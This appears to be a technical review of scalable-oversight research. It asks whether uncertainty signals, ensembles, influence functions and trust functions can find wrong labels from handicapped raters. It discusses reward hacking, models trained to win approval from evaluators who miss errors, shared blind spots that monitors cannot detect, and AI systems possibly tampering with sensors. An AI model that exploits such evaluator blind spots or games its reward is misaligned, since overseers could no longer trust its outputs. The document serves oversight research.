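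Training a language model on the scores can enlarge this shift, multiplying the relative odds of the favoured response by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3. Meanwhile, the entropy of the reward model's prediction falls from 1 bit to 0.997, a slight increase in certainty that is too small for a developer to notice.

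Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and did not measure any raters. Most of the public evidence of strain they cite is about content moderators, whose working conditions may differ from those of people comparing chatbot answers. An experiment with handicapped raters could test the mechanism more easily, because the experimenter can put every rater under the same condition. That would make the fraction f 100%, and the same δ would move a preference from 50% to 65%.

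### What several reward models add

Training several reward models makes it possible to divide uncertainty into two parts. In *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) use the identity

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

If two reward models both predict 50%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and none of it comes from disagreement. If one predicts 10% and the other 90%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but 0.53 bits of it come from disagreement.

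On the hard cases where the rater errs 35% of the time, every ensemble member trained on enough labels will give the correct answer a probability of 65%. The entropy of their average prediction (the total entropy) stays high while their disagreement falls towards zero, so a developer who looks only at disagreement misses a warning that a single model would have given. In simulations by Bernardino and Aparicio, reviewing the 10% of cases with the most disagreement caught a smaller share of the ensemble's errors than reviewing the 10% with the highest total entropy, by 13 to 65 percentage points. The simulations used artificial data and no trained models, and the size of the difference depended heavily on the settings.

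Neither measure can reveal a mistake that all the members make with confidence. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, treat each model's scoring error as the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u. If the parts are independent and there are J models, then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

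Averaging reward models' scores reduces the individual part of their error but not the shared part, while disagreement depends only on the individual part. For example, if five models each have an error variance of 1.25, all of it individual, their average score has an error variance of 0.25 and their disagreement is 1. If 1 of that 1.25 is shared instead, disagreement drops to 0.2 even though the average score is much less accurate, with an error variance of 1.05.

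Reward models trained on the same rater's labels can learn the same errors, and starting from the same language model can add more shared errors. In one audit of real models, Afrin and Shihab found that combining four reduced error only about as much as combining 1.5 independent models would.

They also prove that nobody can work out the shared error from the scores alone. Suppose all five models give a friendly but incorrect answer a score of 2. Its quality might really be 2, or it might be 0.5 with every model overrating it by 1.5. The scores, and any statistic calculated from them, would be the same in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires further assumptions or a measure of quality that does not come from the ensemble.

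True labels from an unhandicapped source can serve as the anchor, but random mistakes in them make the models appear to share more error than they do, without affecting how much the models disagree. The disputed official answers in QuALITY could have this effect. Afrin and Shihab show that two anchors with unrelated errors would correct for it, and suggest pairing an exact test with a separate judge. Good anchors are scarce outside tasks with checkable answers. Two judges from different model families had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

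Comparing several raters has the same limit. For linear students, Li and Cai show that disagreement among raters reveals how each rater's error differs from the group's average error, but not the average error itself. They also show that the number of true labels needed to decide how much weight to give each rater depends on the number of raters, not on the size of the student model.

In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) criticize ensembles and related methods more broadly. A model's expected error consists of noise in the data, bias (the error that remains after averaging over many training runs) and variance between runs. Disagreement between models measures only variance, and often only part of it. Models that start from different random settings but learn from the same labels do not show how much a different sample of labels would have changed them.

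The main illustration is an ensemble of small neural networks fitted to a curve with sharp bends. Every network smooths out the bends, so the networks agree with one another but are all wrong. The correct data points there lie far from the ensemble's curve, so the ensemble overestimates the noise, which is an indirect warning of the error. A reward model that has learned its rater's systematic errors would probably lack even this warning, because its predictions match its training labels.

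### What each handicap should produce

These results allow some predictions about the three handicaps. The predictions are inferences from the arithmetic rather than experimental findings, and each depends on how the rater responds to the limit.

Withholding information should produce errors that the reward model's uncertainty can reveal when raters know they are guessing. Suppose raters can answer 600 of 1,000 questions from general knowledge and guess on the other 400, getting 200 wrong. If the reward model can tell the two kinds of question apart, it will predict about 50% on the guesses, and its uncertainty will detect the wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.875. If raters have to guess on every question, all the predictions will be near 50% and the AUROC will fall to 0.5.

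Raters who see only part of the evidence are more likely to make errors that the reward model's uncertainty doesn't reveal. For example, 100 comparisons might look identical without the source document, with answer A correct in 60 of them. If A always comes with the more impressive quotation, every rater may choose it. The reward model will then predict A with near certainty and be wrong 40 times. A control model given the same evidence but trained on the true labels would predict A at 60%, because the correct answer is uncertain without the document even when the raters all agree.

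Time limits should produce a mixture of error types. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide labelling error into parts due to the item's difficulty, the rater's stable tendencies, and situational noise such as fatigue or distraction. Errors from situational noise should be close to random, so the reward model's uncertainty will not show which labels they affect. Errors caused by difficulty should be easier to find if the reward model can recognise what makes an item hard, such as the length of a document. Stable tendencies will partly cancel out when they differ between raters, but shortcuts that all hurried raters share will not.

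The result could change during training. In a programming task, if 40% of hurried evaluators notice a certain kind of bug, 60% approve the program, and the entropy of the reward model's prediction is 0.97 bits. If only 5% notice it, 95% approve and the entropy is 0.29 bits. Uncertainty would therefore reveal bugs that some evaluators catch but mostly fail to reveal those that almost everyone misses. RLHF rewards the programming model for writing bugs that fewer evaluators notice, so an AUROC measured before RLHF may overstate how well uncertainty reveals errors afterward.

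Unlike a group of people, a weaker model used as the rater may always give the same label to the same comparison. Its labels then contain no random variation, so a reward model with enough capacity and data could eventually predict every label, right or wrong, and its uncertainty would disappear. With less data, the reward model's uncertainty should be highest where the weak model's labels are hard to predict, which may or may not be where they are wrong. Recording the weak model's probabilities as labels would preserve its uncertainty but would not reveal its confident mistakes.

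A trained model's labels can easily exceed the 50% error limit. Diochnos notes that labels from an earlier model may be wrong more than half the time in some parts of a task, even when that model is accurate overall.

### When the reward model knows more than its rater

All of these predictions assume that the reward model starts with no information about the task. Real reward models usually start as language models that have already learned a good deal about it, and what they have learned may conflict with a wrong label.

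A simple calculation illustrates such a conflict. Suppose the model's prior knowledge counts for as much as ten labels, nine of them favouring the correct answer, so it starts by giving that answer a 90% chance. The raters are always wrong on this kind of case, so each new label favours the other answer. After 8 labels the prediction has fallen to 50%, and after 80 it has reached 10%. The prediction's entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit and then returns to 0.47. The reward model's uncertainty would therefore reveal the systematic error only for a limited period of training.

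How long that period lasts depends on how strongly the model resists fitting the labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi list three explanations from earlier theories for why students outperform their teachers: the student has more capacity, its training discourages complicated rules more strongly, or training stops before it has learned the teacher's errors. Lang et al.'s theory of weak-to-strong training adds that a student can learn to answer questions its teacher was not confident about, even if the developer leaves those questions out of training. A developer could therefore train the reward model without a doubtful group of labels and see what it predicts for those cases. The developer would first need some reason to doubt that group.

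Ensembles might also be more useful here than the general argument suggests. Reward models built from different language models will have different prior knowledge, so some may take longer than others to learn an error that the raters make consistently. The models would disagree about the error during that time. Models that start from the same language model and differ only in their random settings are likely to learn the error at about the same time.

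In practice, it is hard to know when to check the reward model's uncertainty, because without true labels the developer cannot tell whether a model that predicts 50% is unlearning a right answer from bad labels or learning one from good labels. The developer could save copies of the model throughout training and send the cases where its preferred answer changed to a better judge. This would help a little, but some of those changes will be corrections of the model's own mistakes, so the judge would still need to know which answer is right.

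## How well uncertainty signals have found wrong labels in tests

No published study appears to have run the complete experiment, in which researchers handicap a rater, train a reward model on the rater's labels and check the model's uncertainty against the true labels. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used both small models and people short of time to produce unreliable labels, but they aimed to compare ways of training language models on these labels, not to find the wrong ones.

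The evidence is partial. Some tests use a real reward model but artificial label errors. Others use real errors but measure the uncertainty of the rater or of a group of models, without training a reward model on their output.

### A reward model's doubts about its own labels

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, came closest to the complete experiment. They took 15,000 human comparisons of chatbot responses and flipped some of the labels to imitate a biased rater. In one version they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response, and in another they flipped 4.17% to favour the response that flattered or agreed with the user more. They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each set and tested how well several signals picked out the flipped labels.

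Two of these signals measure the reward model's uncertainty: the entropy of its prediction and the probability it gives to the recorded label. Neither did much better than guessing.

| Signal | AUROC for flips towards length | AUROC for flips towards flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the reward model's prediction | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Reward model's confidence in the recorded label | 0.62 | 0.59 |
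| Influence on a trusted set of comparisons | 0.80 | 0.71 |

A developer using entropy would have to review about 10,100 of the 15,000 labels to catch 80% of the flips towards length. They would have to review 12,000 if they picked labels at random, and about 5,500 if they used influence scores.

The reward model's low accuracy probably explains the poor result for confidence. The accuracies in the paper imply that it was right on about 47% of held-back comparisons, and that a model trained on the unflipped labels was right on only 49%. Unless those figures contain a mistake, neither model had learned enough about people's preferences to notice a wrong label. A good reward model should have contradicted many of the flips, because they were well below the 50% limit. People had preferred the shorter response in 43% of the held-back comparisons, so if the training data were similar, Min and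 colleagues flipped only about 15% of the labels that favoured a shorter response.

The flattery experiment is harder to dismiss, because its reward model was right on about 64% of the held-back comparisons and entropy still had an AUROC of only 0.53. In both experiments, the signals scored labels that the model had already trained on four times, so the model may have memorised some of the flipped labels.

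Influence functions, the method that Min and colleagues recommend, estimate how a reward model's performance on a trusted set of comparisons would change if one training label counted slightly more:

influence of d = −∇L(trusted set)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(d)

Here ℓ(d) is the training penalty for the label on comparison d, and L is the total penalty on the trusted set. The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises a penalty fastest, and H is a matrix that describes how the training penalty curves. The influence is negative if fitting the label helps the model fit the trusted set and positive if it makes the trusted set harder to fit, so a positive influence makes the label suspect.

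The results depend heavily on the choice of trusted set. The set for the length test was designed to expose the bias that the researchers had planted, and consisted of 2,629 comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter response. A trusted set from a different collection of comparisons reduced the AUROC to 0.62, but 50 well-chosen comparisons were enough. The method therefore suits a developer who already suspects a particular bias and can get a few good labels, but is less suited to finding errors that nobody has thought of.

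People also re-examined the 100 labels with the most harmful influence in the original, unflipped data. They judged 47 to be wrong, compared with 13 in a random 100. The flipping experiment treated the original labels as true. If about 13% of them were wrong, some of the apparent false alarms were correct detections, and the AUROCs in the table may be too low.

In another experiment, Min and colleagues simulated an expert and a non-expert who gave different weights to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a reward model on the non-expert's 8,218 labels, about 73% of which matched the expert's. They then used 432 expert labels to compute influence scores and adjusted the non-expert's weights based on those scores, which raised the match rate by 15.8 points. This set-up has a flawed rater, a reward model trained on that rater's labels, and a true label for every comparison,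 but they did not test confidence or entropy on it. Doing so would provide the missing experiment for a programmed rater.

### Reading the rater's internal activity

When the rater is a language model, researchers can look for signs of error in its internal activity. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small neural network to predict whether a weak model's label is right, using the weak model's internal activity at the end of its answer. This network, the trust function, learns from questions with known answers and then scores the weak model's labels on other questions.

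The main results were AUROCs of 0.92 on general-knowledge questions, 0.83 and 0.84 on mathematics, and 0.91 on chess puzzles. In chess, the weak model found the right move in only 7% of puzzles, but 95% of the labels the researchers kept for training were right. The researchers trained the chess function on other puzzles from the same collection, so this result does not show that trust scores carry over to new data. They trained the other functions on different datasets.

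The 0.92 is an average over five tests. The AUROC was at least 0.997 on three (the two ARC science tests and OpenBookQA), but 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. The trust function was trained on about 100,000 labelled questions from MMLU. MMLU's auxiliary training set is about that size and includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA. If Uzunoğlu and colleagues used that set, the function may have been trained on many of the test questions and their answers.

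An overlap would also explain the odd result that trust functions trained and tested on the same benchmark had a lower average AUROC (0.82) than the function transferred from MMLU (0.92). Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute this to MMLU's much larger size, which may well have contributed. The results on SciQ and SocialIQA are still the safer guide to performance on new questions. Average AUROC on those two benchmarks was about 0.81 with this weak model and 0.74 with another.

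Changing the format of the task removed most of the signal. A trust function trained on chess puzzles had an AUROC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions.

To compare trust functions with other signals, the researchers used each signal to select the same number of weak labels, then trained stronger student models on the selected labels. The table gives the average accuracy of three of the eight students on the general-knowledge tests.

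| Labels used for training | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 72.0% | 79.4% |
| Random choice of weak labels | 74.7% | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| Highest weak-model confidence | 75.1% | 78.8% | 85.7% |
| Highest confidence after five worked examples | 77.9% | 79.4% | 86.5% |
| Agreement between two weak models | 76.7% | 77.2% | 85.1% |
| Highest score from an outside reward model | 78.4% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
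| Highest trust score | 80.9% | 80.0% | 87.1% |
| True labels | 81.2% | 80.6% | 87.0% |

Three of the eight students did worse when trained on labels selected by agreement than on labels selected at random. Six did worse with labels selected by a reward model than with randomly selected ones, even though the researchers used the best of three reward models and verifiers for each test. One student's accuracy fell from 86.7% before any training to 84.1% after training on SciQ labels that a reward model had selected.

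These figures measure how useful the selected labels were for training, which can differ from how many were right, because correct labels on very easy questions may teach a student little. Trust functions favoured easy examples, but students trained on the labels they selected still did well. In chess, random puzzles of matching difficulty gave smaller students only part of the benefit and larger students none, so label quality probably mattered too.

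The trust function's advantage over simpler signals was sometimes small. For the smallest Qwen student, confidence after five worked examples did slightly better than the trust function (61.8% against 61.6%). In mathematics, a specialised reward model with 72 billion parameters beat it in one of two settings.

The chess results also show that errors in the labels treated as true can make a signal look worse than it is. Some moves that the puzzle collection marked as wrong had high trust scores. A chess engine rated many of these moves above the official answer, and 66% of them led to a winning checkmate.

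A trust function needs access to the rater's internal activity, so developers cannot use one on human raters. They could instead train a similar network on the reward model's activity. The classifier that Burns and colleagues trained on their student models' activity suggests that this is worth trying, but it also needed true labels.

### Disagreement between models

Two studies in 2023 tested whether using an ensemble of reward models stops language models from exploiting reward-model errors. Neither tested whether ensembles find wrong labels. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels at random and found that penalising responses on which the ensemble disagreed still reduced exploitation. Eisenstein and colleagues showed that ensembles reduce exploitation but don't eliminate it, because their members can share errors, especially if they start from the same pretrained model.

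Random label flips are an easy test for an ensemble because they give its members no common mistake to learn. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) has a similar limitation. Its method reduces the reward for an action when several learned estimates of the action's value differ, or when three simulated annotators disagree. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small simulated environments and still worked when the annotations contained random noise. But Singha assumes that reward errors grow with uncertainty, which is untrue of mistakes that every annotator makes.

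*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured how much error a group of models shares. Six language models simulated people in 12 countries answering 60 survey questions, and real surveys supplied the true answers. An estimate counted as wrong if it was clearly more than ten percentage points off, after allowing for sampling error. Disagreement between the models detected wrong estimates with an AUROC of 0.71 for one country's answers and 0.87 for the difference between two countries.

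The gap between those figures comes from shared error. About 58% of the variance in the models' errors was common to all six, so disagreement among them could not reveal it. About 65% of that common part was also the same in every country. If all six models overstate support for a policy by 15 points in both France and Japan, they agree on a wrong figure for each country, but the estimated difference between the countries is right.

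Zerhoudi tested this explanation by estimating the constant error from human answers in seven countries and subtracting it from the estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 points to 12.9. The AUROC for single countries hardly changed, from 0.72 to 0.71, as expected if disagreement had never reflected the error that the correction removed.

In reward models, the same cancellation doesn't remove the error caused by a rater who prefers confident answers. Only the difference between two scores matters, and this preference changes that difference by raising one response's score relative to the other's.

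Even for differences between countries, agreement between models did not reliably mean that an estimate was right. Zerhoudi calculated that if people assessed the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement, the share of wrong estimates among the remaining comparisons with a clear verdict would fall only from 63.7% to 54.8%. About half of the remaining comparisons had no clear verdict. In a separate check that kept only the models' most popular answer to each question, the AUROC was 0.61 for differences and 0.35 for single countries. For single countries, agreement tended to be higher when the answers were wrong, though the way of choosing answers may have contributed.

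Comparing different models' answers was still much better at finding wrong estimates than asking one model repeatedly. For five of the six models, the spread of a model's own answers detected its wrong estimates of differences with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58. Disagreement between models had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80 on the same estimates.

### The confidence of AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and asking such a judge how sure it is takes almost no extra work. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tested whether the answer is informative. It used ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which 100 people each decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, predicted how the 100 labels would divide for each of 3,113 pairs.

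The judge's predictions were about three times as far off as random variation between annotators would explain, yet its stated confidence averaged more than 90 out of 100. Neither its stated confidence nor the entropy of its predictions tracked the size of the error.

In a test with simulated three-sided dice, the judge reported more confidence when it had less useful information. It had to predict 100 rolls of a weighted die from a description. Its stated confidence averaged 91 when it had no useful description and predicted poorly, but 15 when the description was detailed enough for almost perfect predictions.

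A judge can have high entropy without being wrong. If people are evenly split over a sentence pair, a judge that predicts the split exactly has high entropy and no error. Lail therefore estimated the judge's ignorance separately from the annotators' disagreement. The method counts each prediction as a certain number of human labels and adds the number of real labels already collected. A larger total means less ignorance. On ChaosNLI each prediction counted as about five labels, so a pair with no human labels had a total of about 5 and a pair with ten had about 15.

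When experts could label only a tenth of the pairs, choosing those with the highest estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, while choosing those with the highest entropy removed 8.2. But choosing the pairs with the fewest human labels removed 14.3. Each of the judge's predictions carried about the same weight, so the estimate of ignorance depended almost entirely on the number of human labels. The experiment supports collecting labels where few exist, but provides little evidence that a developer can tell which of the judge's predictions are wrong.

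Confidence was more useful when researchers measured it from repeated answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI system search the web and check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. They ran the system 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and took the most common verdict. The system's confidence was the share of answers that matched this verdict.

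The AI system was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Replacing the AI's verdicts with the human ones on those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

These percentages imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes. About 111 were among the 280 low-confidence sentences, so reviewing 15% of the cases would expose nearly half of the errors. The other 125 were on higher-confidence sentences, which nobody checked. The human raters made about 80 mistakes on the low-confidence sentences, so replacing the AI's verdicts with theirs gave a net gain of about 30 correct verdicts. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to report the result, so the gain might be smaller on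 new ones.

Showing people the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict, improved their verdicts and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. When they saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. As raters gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping.

Repeated answers from a single model were informative here but nearly useless in Zerhoudi's surveys. One possible reason is that a fact-checker can find different evidence on different attempts, while a model with a fixed misconception about a country repeats it. If so, repeated sampling will find errors caused by an unlucky search more easily than those caused by a mistaken belief.

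### Correcting for the rater's reliability

A developer who knows how often raters err on each kind of case can train a reward model to account for those errors without finding the individual wrong labels. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry formula according to how closely a rater's choices are expected to match their real preferences. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, this produced preference models that gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods.

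The simplest adjustment of this kind, given here as an illustration, includes an error rate e:

P(rater picks A) = (1 − e) · σ(r(A) − r(B)) + e · σ(r(B) − r(A))

Suppose raters choose a friendly wrong answer over a terse correct one 70% of the time. An ordinary reward model learns to give the correct answer a 30% chance. If the developer knows that raters err on 80% of such cases and adjusts the model for this, it gives the correct answer about an 83% chance. Knowing the error rate therefore makes it possible to correct errors that the reward model's uncertainty would not reveal, even where raters are wrong more than half the time.

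A wrong estimate of the error rate can make the adjusted model more confident in the wrong answer than an ordinary reward model would be. If the developer assumes that raters err on 20% of these cases, for example, the adjusted model gives the correct answer only a 17% chance. The developer cannot tell from the raters' choices which error rate is right, because the choices are the same whichever rate the developer assumes.

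In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) continue the work on raters who see only part of what happened, and try to explain raters' mistakes instead of only counting them. To rely less on an exact account of raters' beliefs, they introduce a weaker requirement, called belief model covering, and make a preliminary proposal to use the internal representations of large pretrained models.

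### How far signals depend on true labels

Most of the signals that performed well used true labels at some stage. Trust functions had an AUROC of 0.76 in chess after learning from 100 labelled puzzles, 0.84 after 1,000 and 0.96 after 50,000. In the general-knowledge tests, the researchers also used true labels to decide how many weak labels each method kept. Influence functions need a trusted set, and five worked examples require five true labels.

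True labels can also enter a method less visibly. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) used agreement between weak raters to select training labels for a reward model that scores individual steps of reasoning about biology. Some raters were language-model judges with different prompts, and others were models that tried to finish the reasoning from a given step. Training only on steps where the raters agreed, both on that step and on similar ones, used about 62% of the labels and worked about as well as using all of them.

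But the judges saw the correct final answer to each problem, and an attempt to finish the reasoning counted as a success only if it reached that answer. The raters that agreed therefore already had part of the truth. Chan and colleagues also evaluated the method by how well the reward model picked the best of eight attempts at a problem. They had no expert labels for the steps, so they could not measure how many wrong labels the selection had removed.

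Some signals worked without true labels. Zerhoudi's measure of disagreement used only the models' outputs, and the fact-checking system's confidence was a count of its own answers. In chess, selecting labels by the weak model's confidence gave one student an accuracy of 36.9%, compared with 27.0% for random selection and 35.4% for the trust function. However, none of these three signals came from a reward model trained on flawed labels. Min and colleagues tested two signals that did, and both were little different from guessing.

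A developer also needs true labels to find out whether a signal works on a new task and where to set the threshold. Uzunoğlu and colleagues show how many this can take. They wanted a trust score above which no more than 10% of the chess labels would be wrong, and had 3,000 labelled puzzles for setting it. To allow for luck, they added a safety margin to the error rate they observed:

margin = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

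Here n is the number of labelled puzzles above the threshold and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, set at 10%. About 470 puzzles were above the threshold, so the margin was 4.9 percentage points and at most about 5% of those labels could be wrong. The threshold kept 16% of the weak labels, and the error rate on separate puzzles stayed below 10%.

The formula assumes that the developer chose the threshold before looking at the labels. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues corrected for having tried 3,000 thresholds, the lowest error rate they could guarantee was about 15%, so no threshold met the target. Choosing the threshold on one set of labelled cases and checking it on another avoids the correction, but requires more true labels.

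## How closely a handicapped rater resembles one judging a superhuman system

A developer whose system knows more than every available expert cannot collect more true labels. The developer would have to choose an uncertainty signal because it had worked on deliberately handicapped raters, and hope that it also worked on raters who didn't know enough to judge the system's answers.

William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment team from 2021 to 2024, suggested in a comment on Cotra's post rushing capable people or keeping facts from them, but he doubted that this would be enough. He wrote that people will ultimately need help supervising tasks for which they have not developed the right concepts, or which they could not understand even after years of study.

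### What a missing concept does to a judgment

A surgeon in 1800 choosing between two ways of running a ward could have studied every patient's record for a month and would still not have looked for bacteria. The surgeon might have confidently chosen the ward with fresher air. A programmer with ten minutes to check a program, by contrast, knows what a thorough check would involve and that they haven't done one.

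Another commenter on Cotra's post compared sandwiching to a business owner working with a lawyer on a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but the commenter expected them to write a worse contract than an owner with legal expertise would. Someone replied that the owner could study the relevant law for a year. This would be impractical, but it might work because an owner can learn the law. Saunders was worried about tasks where a year of study would not help.

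The same commenter's other example is closer to that worry. Someone asks an AI system to design a fusion power generator and never thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. They might not think of the question even with more time to study the blueprints. If this person is the rater, they approve the design, and their label shows no uncertainty.

The AI system may not be able to explain what the rater is missing. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has to argue for the most likely next word in a document. The model may find the right word through statistical patterns it cannot describe, while a different word is easier to defend. Training the model to win arguments could then favour the word that is easier to defend. A judge who has not read a story can ask for a quotation from it, but the model in this example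 has no passage it could quote to show that its word is the most likely.

### Why researchers still handicap raters

A manufactured gap lets experimenters give the same comparisons to new raters, score every label, and change one condition while holding the others fixed. They can also start now, without waiting for a system that nobody can check. Cotra thought researchers might be able to do most of the development work while some people can still outperform the model.

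Researchers disagree about how realistic the experiments need to be. One told Cotra that small artificial models of a problem are undervalued, because a good result in a large, realistic experiment could have many causes other than the proposed one. Cotra preferred to practise on something as close as possible to the real task, partly because a solution may depend on details of how large models behave. Both arguments apply to handicapped raters. Experimenters who program a flaw into a rater know exactly why a signal failed, and they can use human raters to find out whether that flaw was worth studying.

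### Five differences and the direction of each bias

A handicapped rater often knows about the handicap. The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues knew they had not read the story, and most started with confidence close to 50%. Someone who lacks a concept gets no such warning, and this difference can change the result completely even if the number of errors stays the same.

In the earlier example of raters who knowingly guessed on 400 of 1,000 questions, the reward model's uncertainty detected the wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.875. If those raters had instead always picked the answer in the more familiar style and been wrong just as often, the reward model would have learned the habit and the AUROC would have been 0.5.

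Handicaps that raters notice therefore tend to make uncertainty look more useful than it would be with unsuspecting raters. The exception is a handicap so severe that raters guess on everything, which leaves no confident predictions for comparison. An experimenter could reduce the bias by giving raters an excerpt that reads like a complete document, and could check that they suspected nothing by asking how sure they are.

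The pattern of errors also matters, because people who lack the same concept are likely to make the same mistakes. A test with randomly flipped labels is therefore too easy. Tests with a weak model's natural mistakes may also be too easy, for a reason Burns and colleagues call imitation saliency. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, having learned from so much human writing, so they may easily copy human errors. Today's strong models have had no comparable training in imitating weak models, and Burns and colleagues warn that this may inflate their results.

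If a reward model already assigns some probability to raters making a particular error, a few labels could be enough for it to learn that they do. Suppose it initially assigns 90% probability to the theory that raters choose the correct answer and 10% to the theory that they choose the popular one, with a 10% slip rate under either theory. On a question where the two answers differ, one label for the popular answer makes the theories equally likely. A second such label makes the popular-answer theory 90% likely, and the model then predicts that raters will choose the correct answer only 18% of the time. This prediction applies to every question where the two answers differ, including those on subjects for which the model has no labels.

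In the earlier example, the model had prior knowledge about a single kind of case, and its prediction took eight labels to fall to 50%. With human errors, the period in which uncertainty serves as a warning could be too short to be useful.

A third difference is that most tests use a fixed set of outputs, while RLHF trains the judged model to win the rater's approval. Wen and colleagues found that evaluators approved far more wrong answers after such training, so an AUROC measured on outputs from before training is probably too high. Burns and colleagues list as an open problem whether a reward model that recovers most of the gap would stay accurate when another model is trained to score well on it.

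Consultancy experiments may have the opposite bias, overstating how many wrong labels a deployed system would cause. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares a user deciding whether to accept one model's answer with the judge in a consultancy. But in the usual experiments the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, and a deployed system that is usually right would do this less often.

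The other problem that Burns and colleagues discuss at length is pretraining leakage, where the strong model's training text already contains material from the task. They think it highly likely that simple science questions like those in the SciQ test appear in some form in the text used to train the GPT-4 models. Training on the right answer can make a reward model uncertain about a wrong label. But a superhuman model may have learned its most important abilities without human demonstrations, and Burns and colleagues suspect that such abilities are harder to bring out.

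Leakage can also enter through the responses that raters compare. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that people or stronger models may have written some of the responses used in their reward models' extra training. Those responses would have shown the student what good work looks like. Both kinds of leakage make results look better than they should.

The last difference is where the true labels come from. Experts can share a rater's blind spot, just as a stronger model can share a weaker one's mistakes, and the label gap then leaves out the errors it causes. This makes the reward model's uncertainty look better than it is. The bias can also go the other way, because correctly flagging one of these errors counts as a false alarm. Software tests and the outcomes of games avoid most of this problem, though tests can miss bugs. Cotra warned that even real-world outcomes may stop being reliable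 evidence once AI systems can tamper with the cameras and sensors used to measure them.

Even when the true answers are known, checking a rater's labels against them can overstate how well the rater understands the solutions. Recchia and colleagues point out that most oversight studies check whether a judge made the right decision, not whether the judge found the flaw. Suppose a rater rejects 70 of 100 flawed solutions but identifies the real mistake in only 40. The label gap contains only the 30 solutions the rater accepted, although the rater failed to understand 60. The 30 solutions rejected without finding the real mistake could easily be approved if the judged model learned to avoid whatever had put the rater off.

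Most of these differences make the test easier for an uncertainty signal than the real task. A signal that fails with a handicapped rater is therefore unlikely to work with a superhuman system, but one that succeeds may still fail there.

### Results that changed with the type of gap

The type of handicap seems to matter, so an experimenter may not be able to simply choose the cheapest one. The best evidence for this is *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024). Kenton and colleagues used language models as both debaters and judges, with the judges always weaker, and compared debate and consultancy with direct answering, in which the judge had no help.

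Their tasks included the reading test, in which the judge cannot see the text, and problems in mathematics, programming, logic and image interpretation, in which the judge has the same information but less ability. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. Debate also beat direct answering when the judge lacked the text, but the results were mixed when the judge was only less capable.

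A likely explanation is that a debater can close an information gap by quoting the missing passage. When the judge already has all the information, the debaters can only offer arguments, which the judge may be too weak to follow. A researcher who tested only hidden text would have concluded that debate reliably helps weak judges. Kenton and colleagues did not test reward-model uncertainty, but their result is a good reason to expect uncertainty signals to depend on the type of gap too.

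*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people and weak models respond differently to the same kind of help. If so, a weak model is a doubtful substitute for a person, at least when the rater hears arguments. The paper also argues that the gap between judge and debater should come from several abilities at once, because superhuman systems will probably differ from people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. The setting can matter as much as the rater. In Anthropic's study of automated researchers, a method that worked on small models brought no clear gain in the company's production training.

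Researchers at New York University tried to create a large gap in expertise without hiding anything from the judges. They asked judges with no programming experience to read a short program and an input, then decide which of two outputs the program would produce. GPT-4 had written the wrong output to look plausible. The judges could search the web and took part in either a debate or a consultancy.

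The team ran two pilots, each with five judges who completed two debates and two consultancies apiece. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo argued over fairly easy problems from the HumanEval collection. In the second, Claude 3 Opus argued over harder APPS problems. Claude refused to help when the instructions suggested lying, so the researchers removed that wording. They also gave the model defending the wrong output a false step-by-step record of the program's run, but the model still made obvious mistakes.

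The project stopped there. On easy problems, the models could not argue well for the wrong output, and on hard ones they made too many mistakes whichever side they argued. Judges did so well in consultancies that the researchers decided the set-up was invalid, because it was meant to represent AI systems that can exploit people's ignorance. They did not regard this as evidence against debate.

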